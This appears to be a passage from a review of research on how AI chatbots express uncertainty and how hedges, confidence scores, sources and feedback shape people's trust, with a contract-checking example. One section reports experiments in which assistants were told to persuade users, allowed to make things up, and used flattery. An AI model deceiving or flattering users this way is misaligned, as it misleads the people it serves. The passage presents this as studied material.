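If 80% of the scores in an answer match, a prediction of 70% gives a *Z* of 0.99 and a prediction of 20% gives 0.64. When an answer's scores are more faithful than average, training reinforces that faithfulness in proportion to 1 + *Z*, so the model gains most from faithful answers that it judges correctly. The method also rewards correct answers so that the model does not become faithful by becoming less accurate.

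A second model then turns the scores into hedges and rewrites the answer to read naturally. Because this step is separate, a developer could use different wording for a lawyer and an office worker, or for readers of English and Japanese, without retraining the first model.

Liu and colleagues report that rewarding self-prediction improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained on a single dataset, but the gains carried over to ten tasks without reducing accuracy. Human judges rating qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness preferred the rewritten hedges to those of the strongest rival method 96% of the time on average. But the judges assessed the wording, and hedges that read well may not help people decide which answers to follow.

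*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) explains that, on the scale researchers commonly use for faithfulness, 1 means a model's wording matches its internal confidence perfectly and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. A model that never hedges scores 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is only a little better.

### Developers' rules on expressing uncertainty

OpenAI's *Model Spec* contains the company's published rules for how its models should behave. As a rule of thumb, under the October 2025 version, a model should express doubt whenever this would, or should, change what the user does. It should be more explicit the less certain it is and the worse the consequences of a mistake would be. By this standard, a model that is unsure of a notice period should say so if the office worker is about to act on its answer.

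OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't show how much better each outcome is than the next, so it doesn't settle how sure a model should be before it answers without hedging.

Suppose a test gives 2 points for a confident right answer, 1 for a hedged right answer, 0 for declining to answer, −1 for a hedged wrong answer and −3 for a confident wrong answer. To get the best average score, a model should decline when it is less than 50% sure, hedge when it is between 50% and 67% sure, and answer confidently above that. If a confident wrong answer loses 10 points instead of 3, the model should hedge between 50% and 90%. Tests that only mark answers right or wrong give confident and hedged right answers the same score, and give zero for wrong answers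 and for declining.

One of OpenAI's examples concerns hashes, strings of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so the model can give it from memory. OpenAI considers it a minor fault to put "If I remember correctly" before the right answer. For the hash of "gremlin", the model should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool. Giving a wrong hash breaks the rule even with "I believe" in front of it, though OpenAI considers the mistake worse without a hedge. The aim is for the model to hedge answers that are likely to be wrong, because hedges don't help the reader otherwise.

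Two other parts of OpenAI's rules may lose information. One calls for conversational wording instead of percentages unless someone asks for numbers. That suits ordinary conversation, but in Tao and colleagues' tests GPT-5's numbers separated right answers from wrong ones far better than its words did. The other offers "I think", "I believe" and "It might be" as wording for the same situation, a best guess with a decent chance of being wrong. But when Tao and colleagues asked for sentences at different levels of confidence, one set of examples used "I believe" for moderate confidence, "I think" for low confidence and "it might have been" for the lowest.

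OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested several of the company's models on 596 prompts covering every part of the document that applies to text. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. OpenAI produced these figures itself, using GPT-5 Thinking as the grader, and they cover everything from tone to dangerous requests. The grader judged one reply at a time, which can show whether a hedge suits a particular question, but researchers have to compare many right and wrong answers to find out whether a model hedges more often when it is wrong.

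The models and the rules for their behavior have changed since most of these measurements were made. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec on August 18. Tao and colleagues' figures for GPT-5 don't show how well the newer model hedges. To judge that, an office worker using it would need new measurements, preferably on contracts.

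## What hedges do to acceptance and checking

Suppose the chatbot's reply begins with "I'm not sure, but", and the office worker rejects the answer. She has avoided a mistake if the notice period was wrong, but rejected a correct answer if it was right. A hedge that made her more suspicious of all answers would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. For her to rely on the chatbot more selectively, her doubt has to increase more for wrong answers than for right ones.

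Whether that happens depends on how strongly she reacts to hedges and on where the AI puts them. Suppose she is *d* percentage points less likely to accept an answer when the AI hedges it. If selectivity means the share of right answers she accepts minus the share of wrong ones, then

change in selectivity = *d* × (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged)

If *d* is 40 points and the AI hedges half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, her acceptance falls by 20 points for wrong answers and 4 points for right ones, which widens the gap between them by 16 points. If the AI hedges 30% of both, her acceptance falls by 12 points for both and she is no better at telling them apart. The formula assumes she reacts to every hedge alike. She might react more strongly when an answer already looks odd, such as a notice period of 900 days, in which case even a randomly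 placed hedge could help a little.

The accuracy of people's final answers is a less direct test of selectivity. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) discusses an earlier experiment in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone were right 51% of the time. Anything that made people accept more of the AI's advice improved their results, even though they also accepted more of its wrong advice. Similarly, a warning that made people reject more advice from a usually wrong AI would make them more accurate without making them more selective.

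### Early studies of confidence scores and hedges

Zhang and colleagues wanted a fairer test, so they chose a task that people could do about as well as the AI. They gave 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk census details about strangers, such as age, education and occupation, and asked whether each stranger earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gained 5 cents for a right prediction and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. They had help from a machine-learning model, and half also saw how often the model was right about similar people, for example 8 times out of 10. The researchers had checked that these numbers matched the model's real accuracy. Some participants saw the model's prediction, while others had to choose whether to let the model decide for them without seeing what it predicted.

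People who saw the confidence scores relied on the model more when its confidence was higher, even if they could not see its prediction, but their decisions did not become more accurate. Turning down a doubtful answer helps only someone who can do better without it, as the arithmetic on the value of a hedge showed. Poelitz and colleagues give this explanation, noting that people also struggled with the cases that were hard for the model. An office worker has the same problem if she cannot understand the clause that her chatbot had trouble interpreting.

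People may also fail to use all the information in a confidence score. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) split 100 people into five groups of 20 and gave each person ten visual pattern puzzles. People working alone solved 24.6% of them. Those who saw an AI's answer, which was right on six of the ten puzzles, solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what else they saw. The group that also saw the AI's probability for each option did best, but its advantage over the group that saw only the answer could easily be due to chance.

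The researchers then applied a simple rule to the choices of the group that saw probabilities. The rule took the AI's answer when its most probable option was well ahead of the runner-up, and otherwise kept the person's own choice. It scored 69.5%, about nine points more than the people did. This advantage may be overstated because the researchers applied the rule after the fact, but it suggests that the probabilities contained information that people did not use. Probabilities also didn't help in a separate experiment with logic questions from a law school admission test, where people who saw them solved 47.0% of the questions, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer.

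Chatbot users see verbal hedges more often than probabilities. Kim and colleagues tested such hedges on medical questions in 2024, and later papers describe their results differently. Poelitz and colleagues write that phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang write in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) that "I'm not sure, but" made people rely less on the model when it was wrong, and that the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but" was less effective.

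On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer means getting the question right. If people accepted fewer wrong answers but were no more accurate, they must also have rejected more right ones. So either the hedges only lowered reliance, or one of the two accounts is mistaken about accuracy. The accounts are better evidence that the phrasing of a hedge matters than they are about whether hedges help people reach the right answer.

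Small differences in phrasing can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% and "I'm quite sure it's" 92%. Every rate listed is a multiple of 4%, so each phrase probably had only about 25 responses, and the exact figures are rough. But the 40-point gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is hard to explain by chance.

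Such fine distinctions between phrases would help readers if the phrases reflected differences in a model's internal confidence. In Liu and Cohan's tests, however, the models' internal confidence differed little from one phrase to another. A model might therefore write "pretty sure" in one reply and "quite sure" in the next with about the same internal confidence. Readers would rely on the second far more, but they would be no better at choosing which replies to rely on.

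*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* examined what might happen if the wording of AI explanations matched the model's confidence. People saw different types of explanation for AI answers and judged how likely the answers were to be right. The researchers then selected the cases where the type of explanation suited the model's confidence, such as an unsure explanation for a low-confidence answer. In these cases, people's confidence matched the models' accuracy better than it did with the models' usual explanations. It also separated right answers from wrong ones better for all three models.

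This is good evidence that readers can use well-matched wording. But the researchers did the matching after people had responded, so nobody used a chatbot that consistently hedged in this way. They also measured how confident people were in the answers, which only partly indicates whether people would have acted on them.

### Placing hedges on right and wrong answers

Poelitz and colleagues directly tested the effect of where an AI puts its hedges. In their puzzle experiment, people judged how an AI had followed a partner's instructions for placing pieces. All five groups judged the same moves, but each group saw a different version of what the AI had told its partner.

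One group saw the AI's original messages, which often just repeated the instruction. A second group saw these messages and the board. For the other three groups, the researchers added a precise description of the piece the AI had chosen. One of these three groups saw nothing more. For another, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the last group, they added the same hedges wherever the AI had spread its stated probabilities over many pieces, as a real system would have to do.

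| What the group saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | How sure the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 86 |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 83 |
| Description | 79% | 57% | 86 |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% | 59 |
| Description, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% | 57 |

Poelitz and colleagues summarise the benefit as a fall in accepted wrong moves from 78% to 36%, but this compares the original messages with messages that had both descriptions and well-placed hedges. Descriptions alone lowered the rate to 57%, which is half of the fall. Adding the hedges lowered it to 36%, a drop that was only just statistically significant.

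The descriptions worked without making the AI sound less sure, because they gave people something to compare with the instruction. If a person asks for a pink spiral and reads that the AI has placed a blue one, she can reject the move however confident the message sounds. Similarly, people who saw the board rejected 70% of the AI's wrong moves, even though they rated its apparent confidence at 83. This suggests that people don't simply take confidence for accuracy, at least when they have other evidence.

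The fall from 59% to 34% mentioned earlier isolates the effect of the researchers' hedges, because it compares acceptance of the same wrong moves, all with descriptions, with and without a hedge. Acceptance of the right moves, which the researchers never hedged, fell only from 79% to 74%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Acceptance also fell on wrong moves that had no hedge, from 51% to 37%. People rated the AI as sounding less sure on these moves too, so the hedges elsewhere may have made them read every description more carefully. In the group whose hedges came from the model's own uncertainty, acceptance of unhedged wrong moves instead rose from 56% to 62%, which hints that people may have taken the absence of a hedge as a guarantee. Neither pattern is firm enough to show how people usually treat the unhedged answers of an AI that sometimes hedges.

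The hedges based on the model's own uncertainty were placed little better than at random. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. People still accepted the hedged moves less often than they did with descriptions alone. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% for the wrong moves and from 87% to 49% for the right ones.

The last figure comes from only 13 moves, and the overall differences between this group and the group with descriptions alone could be due to chance. The comparison between the two hedged groups is more reliable. People in both groups read the same hedges and thought the AI sounded about equally unsure, but the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong moves was 37 points with well-placed hedges and 10 points with the model's own hedges.

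If people applied these acceptance rates to 100 moves, 36 of them right, they would accept about 28 right moves and 37 wrong ones with descriptions alone. With the researchers' hedges, they would accept about two fewer right moves and 13 fewer wrong ones. With the model's hedges, they would accept about seven fewer right moves and four fewer wrong ones. The model's hedges would therefore do more harm than good if right and wrong moves matter equally, but they may be worth using when mistakes are more serious. For example, if a wrong notice period does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, avoiding four wrong answers matters far more than keeping seven right ones.

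Giving up a right move may also have done less harm than these figures suggest. Participants could undo a move they doubted, but they could also ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. Someone who questions a right move loses a little time and may still accept it afterwards.

Hedges on factual questions could well do better than this. The model's stated probabilities for the moves in the experiment were no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5). Yona and colleagues report that results for factual questions are usually well above that. The experimenters chose these moves from the early rounds of the game, when the AI made more mistakes than usual.

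Newer models had much the same trouble with the puzzle, though. When Poelitz and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on a larger set of moves, the models' uncertainty had an AUC of 0.55 to 0.66. If these models hedged whenever their uncertainty was higher than usual, they would hedge 57% to 68% of their wrong moves and 41% to 48% of their right ones. By the formula above, a reader who was 25 points less likely to accept a hedged move would become at most about 7 points more selective.

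One reason is that the models were almost as confident when they chose a wrong look-alike piece as when they chose the right one, so adding look-alikes barely raised their uncertainty even though it cut their accuracy by 12 to 25 points at each step. Vague instructions, by contrast, made the models much less certain. A contract might pose both problems. If the office worker asks about "the deadline", the chatbot may well show some doubt about which deadline she means. But if the contract gives one notice period for her company and another for the supplier, the chatbot may report the wrong one without showing any doubt.

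### Whether shown doubt prompts people to check

The office worker could respond to a hedge by opening the contract, whether or not she would otherwise have accepted the answer. If she did, she would lose only the time she spent looking when a hedge was misplaced. Sah and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect her to check, because people in it paid less often for feedback on confident advisers than on unconfident ones.

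Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 for *When Should I Trust This?*, and several said they would use a confidence label to decide whether to check a chatbot's answer further. But the interviewees disagreed about what a label meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked its answer, so she would not need to.

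Someone who reads a label in this last way has less reason to check than if she had seen no label. An AI that shows its confidence on every answer will mark many as fairly certain, and the lost checking on those answers could outweigh the extra checking on doubtful ones.

Villavicencio and colleagues measured checking directly in an experiment with 192 people in the United States, most of them graduates and none with a medical job. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with a prepared AI answer, and four of the eight AI answers were right. Participants could click links in the answer or use a search panel next to it. A quarter of the participants saw the answer with no sign of doubt. Another quarter saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, shown as a bar. A third group saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments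 for and against it, each with its own score. The rest saw the answer with uncertain words shaded in red.

| Where the display showed doubt | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct answers | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 83% | 52% | 66% | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Each argument | 82% | 52% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Individual words | 89% | 57% | 65% | 4.16 |

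None of the displays made people reliably more selective or more accurate. Shading individual words slightly raised overall agreement with the AI, from 67% with no display to 73%, perhaps because the many unshaded words reassured people. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's output instead made people accept fewer wrong responses but also fewer right ones.

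None of the displays reliably increased checking either, and the diagram reduced it. People clicked a link on 32% of questions with the diagram, compared with 56% without any display, and ran a search on 25%, compared with 34%. They also more often reported relying on the AI, although they did not agree with it more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people inspected the diagram, which showed the AI's assessment of its own reliability, instead of looking for outside evidence.

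The fall in searching may have done less harm than it appears to. People who saw the diagram searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. People who saw no display searched on 34% of questions overall, with no reliable difference between right and wrong answers. So the searches people skipped when they had the diagram seem to have been mostly on answers that were right. The researchers did not make this comparison. People with the diagram also took about as long as the others, so it did not obviously save them effort.

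The experiment is a hard test of whether showing an AI's uncertainty can help people. The uncertainty scores came from GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the researchers deliberately left its overconfidence uncorrected. They also balanced the questions by both the AI's uncertainty and whether its answer was right. If this means that high uncertainty was equally common on right and wrong answers, no reader could have used it to tell them apart.

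Averages over all eight questions can also hide changes in checking. If a score of 50% makes people search more and a score of 95% makes them search less, the average might stay the same even though people are responding sensibly to the scores. Some participants said they checked harder when they saw a score near 50% or a lot of red. A better test would vary the uncertainty shown on the same answer and measure whether people check it more when it looks less certain.

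For these reasons, the experiment is only weak evidence for the view that having an answer displaces doubt, which predicts that wording will have little effect on checking. Its participants also still doubted the AI. Even without any display, they clicked a link on more than half of the questions, and many wrote that they knew such systems make mistakes. The search panel beside each medical question also encouraged checking, whereas someone with a forty-page contract and a deadline minutes away has no such encouragement.

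### Giving people something to check

A hedge suggests that an answer may be wrong but, unlike a link to a source, gives the reader nowhere to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) began by asking people to think aloud as they used AI answers, and found that sources, explanations and inconsistencies within explanations all affected how much they relied on those answers. A further study found that clickable sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. A hedge could not have both effects, because it can only lower reliance on the answer that carries it.

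A link can do this because it leads to different evidence in the two cases. If the chatbot links to the clause that contains the notice period, the office worker can check whether it says 90 days, but only if she opens the link. Warren and colleagues, summarising Kim and colleagues' research on sources, note that people who verified the sources became better at judging when to rely on the AI, though some overreliance remained. They also cite research in which people often did not open the links.

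A source that nobody opens may just make an answer look better. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 adults in the United States each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots included source icons that people couldn't click. Before they learned whether the answer was right, people who saw the icons trusted the chatbot a little more than people who saw its confidence as a percentage. The icons appeared on both right and wrong answers, so people couldn't use them to tell which answers were right.

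In the same experiment, the researchers labeled answers high-confidence or low-confidence at random, so some people saw a high-confidence instruction to water a snake plant every day, which is wrong. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62, so the random label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was true.

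The labels changed ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, as the formula predicts for hedges placed at random. The effects were also small, and people on average rated even answers labeled with low confidence, such as "30%", above the midpoint of the scale. Wording may have mattered far more in the trivia game because that game hid the answers. People in this experiment were also rating answers to somebody else's question, with no decision to make and nothing to lose.

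Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator they had seen no longer mattered. Trust fell somewhat more among those who had seen high confidence (0.57 points on average) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41). The difference could be a penalty for confident mistakes, consistent with the view that people judge advisers by their record. It could also partly be the loss of a small boost in trust that the label had initially given the chatbot.

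Explanations also give a reader something to examine, but the 2025 study of sources found that they increased reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones, unless people noticed an inconsistency. If a chatbot reports a notice period of 90 days and then explains that the company must write "two months before the end date", the reader has a reason to doubt the answer even if the chatbot expresses no doubt. But an AI can be consistently wrong, and then its explanation will contain no such clue.

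Cohen and colleagues found that the value of an explanation depends on the task. In one experiment, 27 people solved visual pattern puzzles. They were right 37% of the time on their own and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. After they then read an explanation, their accuracy was 49%, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

Explanations did much better on the law school logic questions, where 20 people saw the AI's answer with an explanation written by ChatGPT and another 20 saw only the answer. People who saw the explanation accepted 89% of the AI's right answers, compared with 63% for those who didn't. When the AI was wrong, they found the right answer 48% of the time, compared with 28%. Overall, they solved 72.5% of the questions, while the AI got 60% right. The groups were small, and the researchers report identical test statistics for two different outcomes, which looks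 like a mistake, so the experiment is worth repeating.

The two tasks may differ in how easily people can test an explanation. A logic question contains all the facts, so a reader can check each step of the argument against the text. Visual patterns are harder to put into words, and the descriptions are harder to check. If so, the office worker would benefit more from an explanation that quotes the clause and works through it than from one about how long notice periods usually are.

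An unsure AI can also ask a question, which shows the user what information it lacks. In the puzzle game, GPT-5 asked for clarification after 17% of instructions when it saw the pieces as images. It asked on 22% of the turns where the AI in the original game had chosen the wrong piece and 11% of the turns where that AI had chosen the right one. GPT-5's questions matched the difficult turns better than the hedges based on GPT-4.1's uncertainty did, but it still asked nothing on most of those turns. GPT-5.5 asked after only 6% of instructions. When GPT-5 worked from written descriptions of the pieces instead of images, it asked more often, but its questions were no longer reliably more common on the difficult turns.

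Users with limited time also have to choose what to check in a long answer. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that marks particular details in an AI's answer, explains how each might be wrong and suggests a way to check it. One explanation might be that the AI may have confused one location with another. The study compared this tool with labels that rated the support for each sentence as low, medium or high. Eighteen people used both versions on different texts and had to make exactly five checks on each text.

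With the sentence labels, people used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on details that turned out to be correct, compared with 0.13 with the tool. They also finished faster with the tool, in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their verdicts on what they checked were right 72.5% of the time with the tool and 62.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The tool seems to have helped people choose what to check more than it helped them judge what they found. Because everyone had to use all five checks, the experiment did not test whether specific warnings would lead people to check when they otherwise would not.

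Warnings about specific parts of an answer can also draw attention away from the rest. Six of the 18 participants worried that following the marks broke up their reading or weakened their grasp of the whole answer, and one admitted that they did not read the unmarked parts very carefully. If such a tool marked the notice period in a summary of the supply contract but missed a mistake in the renewal date, the office worker might look up the notice period and send the renewal date to her manager without reading it.

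## Whether feedback recalibrates trust in AI

A link to the right clause helps the office worker with one answer. If she later finds out whether that answer was right, she can also treat the chatbot's next answer differently. She can estimate how accurate the chatbot is overall by counting its right answers. To learn how well its confidence predicts accuracy, she has to keep separate counts for its confident and hedged answers.

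People need more evidence to learn what a chatbot's hedges mean than to learn how accurate it is overall. Suppose a chatbot is right on 90% of its confident answers and 60% of its hedged ones, and a user learns whether each of 20 answers, 5 of them hedged, was right. She can use all 20 to judge its overall accuracy but only 5 to judge its hedges. There is a 34% chance that at least four of those five will be right, and she would then have little reason to think that hedged answers were less reliable.

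### Learning whether an assistant is any good

Jones and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments to test whether people learn how good an AI assistant is overall, using the two-choice questions described in the first section. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then used a fifth conversation, in which the assistant always argued against the person's initial answer, to see how people judged that record.

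The table gives the share of people who ended up choosing the assistant's answer to the final question.

| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Final question | Always right before | Right half the time | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | One the person was unsure of | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | One the person was unsure of | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | One the person was sure of, and right about | 67% | – | 21% |
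| 3 | No | One the person was sure of, and right about | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | One the person was sure of, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | – |

In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. They followed the good assistant more than the bad one, so the feedback had some effect. But 61% still sided with an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row, even though they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

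Some of them would have changed their answers anyway. Their average confidence in their first answer to the final question was only 21%, and the researchers estimated how many people would switch by chance as

chance of switching = (1 − confidence) ÷ 2

This gives about 40%, so the share of people the bad assistant won over was roughly 20 points above chance. It would have won over fewer people if they had understood its record. With only two options, a source that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can choose the other answer. The assistant happened to be right on about half of the final questions, so the 61% measures how much people deferred to it, not how many mistakes they made.

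Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 other students and no feedback. This time, the assistant's record made no difference. Because the two groups took part at different times, Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not.

Jones and colleagues report in their summary that, with feedback, people trust helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without feedback, they trust helpful assistants 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%. These figures cover only the final question in Experiment 3, and only the people who had a conversation with the assistant, though they read like averages over all four experiments. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

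The assistant was always wrong on that question, which each person had originally answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Among people who had seen the "helpful" assistant get four answers right, 67% then gave up their correct answer on its advice, compared with 38% of those who got no feedback. With feedback, people learned which assistant to trust, but not how to tell which of its answers to trust. This protected them from the bad assistant and made them more likely to follow the good one when it was wrong.

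Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. This fits the first two experiments, in which people followed the assistant so often that trust had little room to grow. It fits Experiment 3 less well, because people followed a good assistant far more when they could see that it was good. Experiment 4 is ambiguous. Agreement with an always-right assistant rose from 83% on the first question to 90% on the last, which could be chance. The rise was larger, starting from 74%, in an unplanned comparison of questions on which the assistant was equally likely to be right.

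### Noticing mistakes without distrusting the source

People without feedback sometimes noticed that the assistant was wrong. Among those who disagreed with it during the first four conversations of Experiment 3, 81% changed their minds when its answer was true and 48% when its answer was false. Yet people who had resisted several false arguments followed the bad assistant on the final question about as often as others followed the good one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

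This ability to resist false arguments also depended on how confident people were. Pooling all four experiments, the researchers estimated that people who were 90% sure of an answer were about 17 points easier to persuade of a truth than of a falsehood. At 50% confidence, the difference was only about one point. People usually consult a chatbot about things they are unsure of, so they will often be about as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of a truth. Confidence is also a poor guide to who should resist, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

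The design removed one clue that people might normally use, which is how often an adviser agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung found that people judge an adviser partly by this when they get no feedback. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) also links people's reliance on a model to whether it agrees with them when they feel confident. In the first four conversations, every assistant agreed with the person exactly twice, and the person had been right about exactly two of the questions, so nobody could learn anything from the rate of agreement. People who know the subject and use an assistant that is often obviously wrong may therefore learn something without feedback, even though this study found that people learn nothing.

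### Static hints and human advisers

Half of the participants in Experiment 3 did not talk with the assistant and saw only a message that labeled one answer correct, with no reasons. On the final question, 17% of them adopted the answer in the message, compared with 42% of those who talked with the assistant. This counts against the simplest version of the view that having an answer displaces doubt, since an answer without reasons had little effect on people who already had their own.

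Feedback also affected how often people followed hints. With feedback, people followed hints from a source with a perfect record 25% of the time and hints from one that was always wrong 6% of the time. Without feedback, the rates were 19% and 16%. The effect of the record was not reliably smaller for hints than for conversations, so people may have been learning that a signal was useful rather than building a relationship with the assistant.

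The conversations were persuasive for other reasons. When the researchers classified the strategies the assistants used, flattery was the one most closely associated with persuading people, even when they counted only flattery in the assistant's first message. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused people to agree. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves more expert in a subject were not.

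In Experiment 4, 263 adults recruited online received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone got feedback. On the final question, people followed GPT-5's advice 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the rates were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The human advisers were other participants rather than experts, so these results do not show that people refuse to give human experts credit for being right. The advisers had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them. Almost half the time, this meant arguing against their own first answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. When the answer they were defending was true, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. For example, one claimed that Mount Everest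 is less than a mile tall. Someone who learns that such an adviser was right may reasonably think the adviser was lucky.

### How far the results carry over

The assistants in these experiments were told to persuade people as effectively as they could and were allowed to make things up. A chatbot that gets a notice period wrong by accident has no such instructions, so it might argue less forcefully or back down if the office worker questioned it. Despite their instructions, the AI models in the experiments abandoned their position in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which the answer was true. An assistant backing down could therefore be a useful but rare warning that its answer is wrong.

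Participants may also have been more compliant because they earned nothing for being right and because Experiments 1 and 2 ended on a question they were unsure of. Experiment 3 removed the second problem and the same pattern still appeared, which makes the main result more convincing. Participants also had only five short conversations in one sitting, with assistants whose track records were mostly extreme. In Experiment 1, they did not reliably distinguish, on the final question, between an assistant that had been right half the time and one that had never been right.

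None of the four experiments tested what people learn about an assistant's confidence, because the researchers varied how often the assistant was right but not how sure it sounded.

### One accuracy figure set against stated confidence

An older experiment studied a model's track record alongside its stated confidence. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, asked 1,224 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 predictions, people gave an answer, saw a machine-learning model's prediction and confidence, and then gave a final answer.

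The researchers varied three things about the model. Its confidence always stayed either between 50% and 80% or between 80% and 100%. They told people it had been right on either 60% or 90% of earlier cases. After 20 predictions, they reported that it had got either 55% or 95% of them right. That last figure was the only feedback people received on the model, so they never learned which predictions had been wrong.

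In the second half of the experiment, the model's reported record had the largest effect on behaviour. When people disagreed with the model, those who had seen the 95% figure switched to its answer more often than those who had seen 55%, by 0.75 standard deviations. The accuracy claimed at the start made a difference of 0.19 standard deviations. The model's confidence had no reliable effect on switching, although people rated a prediction as more likely to be right when its confidence score was higher. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treated accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. They also suspect that people used the confidence score as a starting point for their own ratings, since both were numbers from 0 to 1.

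Like the experiments with assistants, this one tested whether people learn about overall quality. They could learn only crudely about confidence. A model that is always at least 80% confident but gets 55% right is overconfident, so people who saw both figures should have discounted its high confidence. The researchers report no meaningful interaction between the two figures. But participants could not find out whether the model's more confident predictions were right more often, and each person saw only a narrow range of confidence. These limits may explain why the result differs from that of Zhang and colleagues, who found that people followed a model more when it was more confident. Their model's confidence varied widely from case to case.

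The feedback was also misleading, although it was true. In the second half, every version of the model made the same 20 predictions and got 16 of them (80%) right, so the 55% figure understated how well the model would do and the 95% figure overstated it. The researchers had chosen the first 20 cases to produce this contrast, but a sample that small can also mislead by chance. A model that gets 11 of 20 cases right could have a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 32% to 77%. People who saw the 55% figure would have done better to follow the model more, because their own first answers in the second half were right only 63% of the time.

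### Confident mistakes and slow recovery

To learn how far to trust an AI's stated confidence, people need to see both how confident it was in each answer and whether that answer was right. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) provided both in a betting game. Participants saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, and then learned whether it was. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could rely on their own knowledge or look up the answer.

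The AI was normally right 70% of the time. Its confidence ranged from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. These ranges hardly overlap and imply an AUC of about 0.96, well above the usual values for real models. A participant who learned to accept answers with confidence above 50% would seldom go wrong.

One group saw 60 such questions. A second group saw ten, then five that the AI answered wrongly with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal ones. After these mistakes, the second group bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in the first group, and judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%. They went on to earn 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. A third group saw five right answers with very low confidence at the same point, and their bets fell less. Similarly, when people judged human advisers in Sah and colleagues'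 experiments, overconfidence did more damage than underconfidence.

The researchers then varied the number of confident mistakes.

| Confident mistakes | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Judgements right, up to question 40 | Judgements right, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
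| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 80% | 86% |
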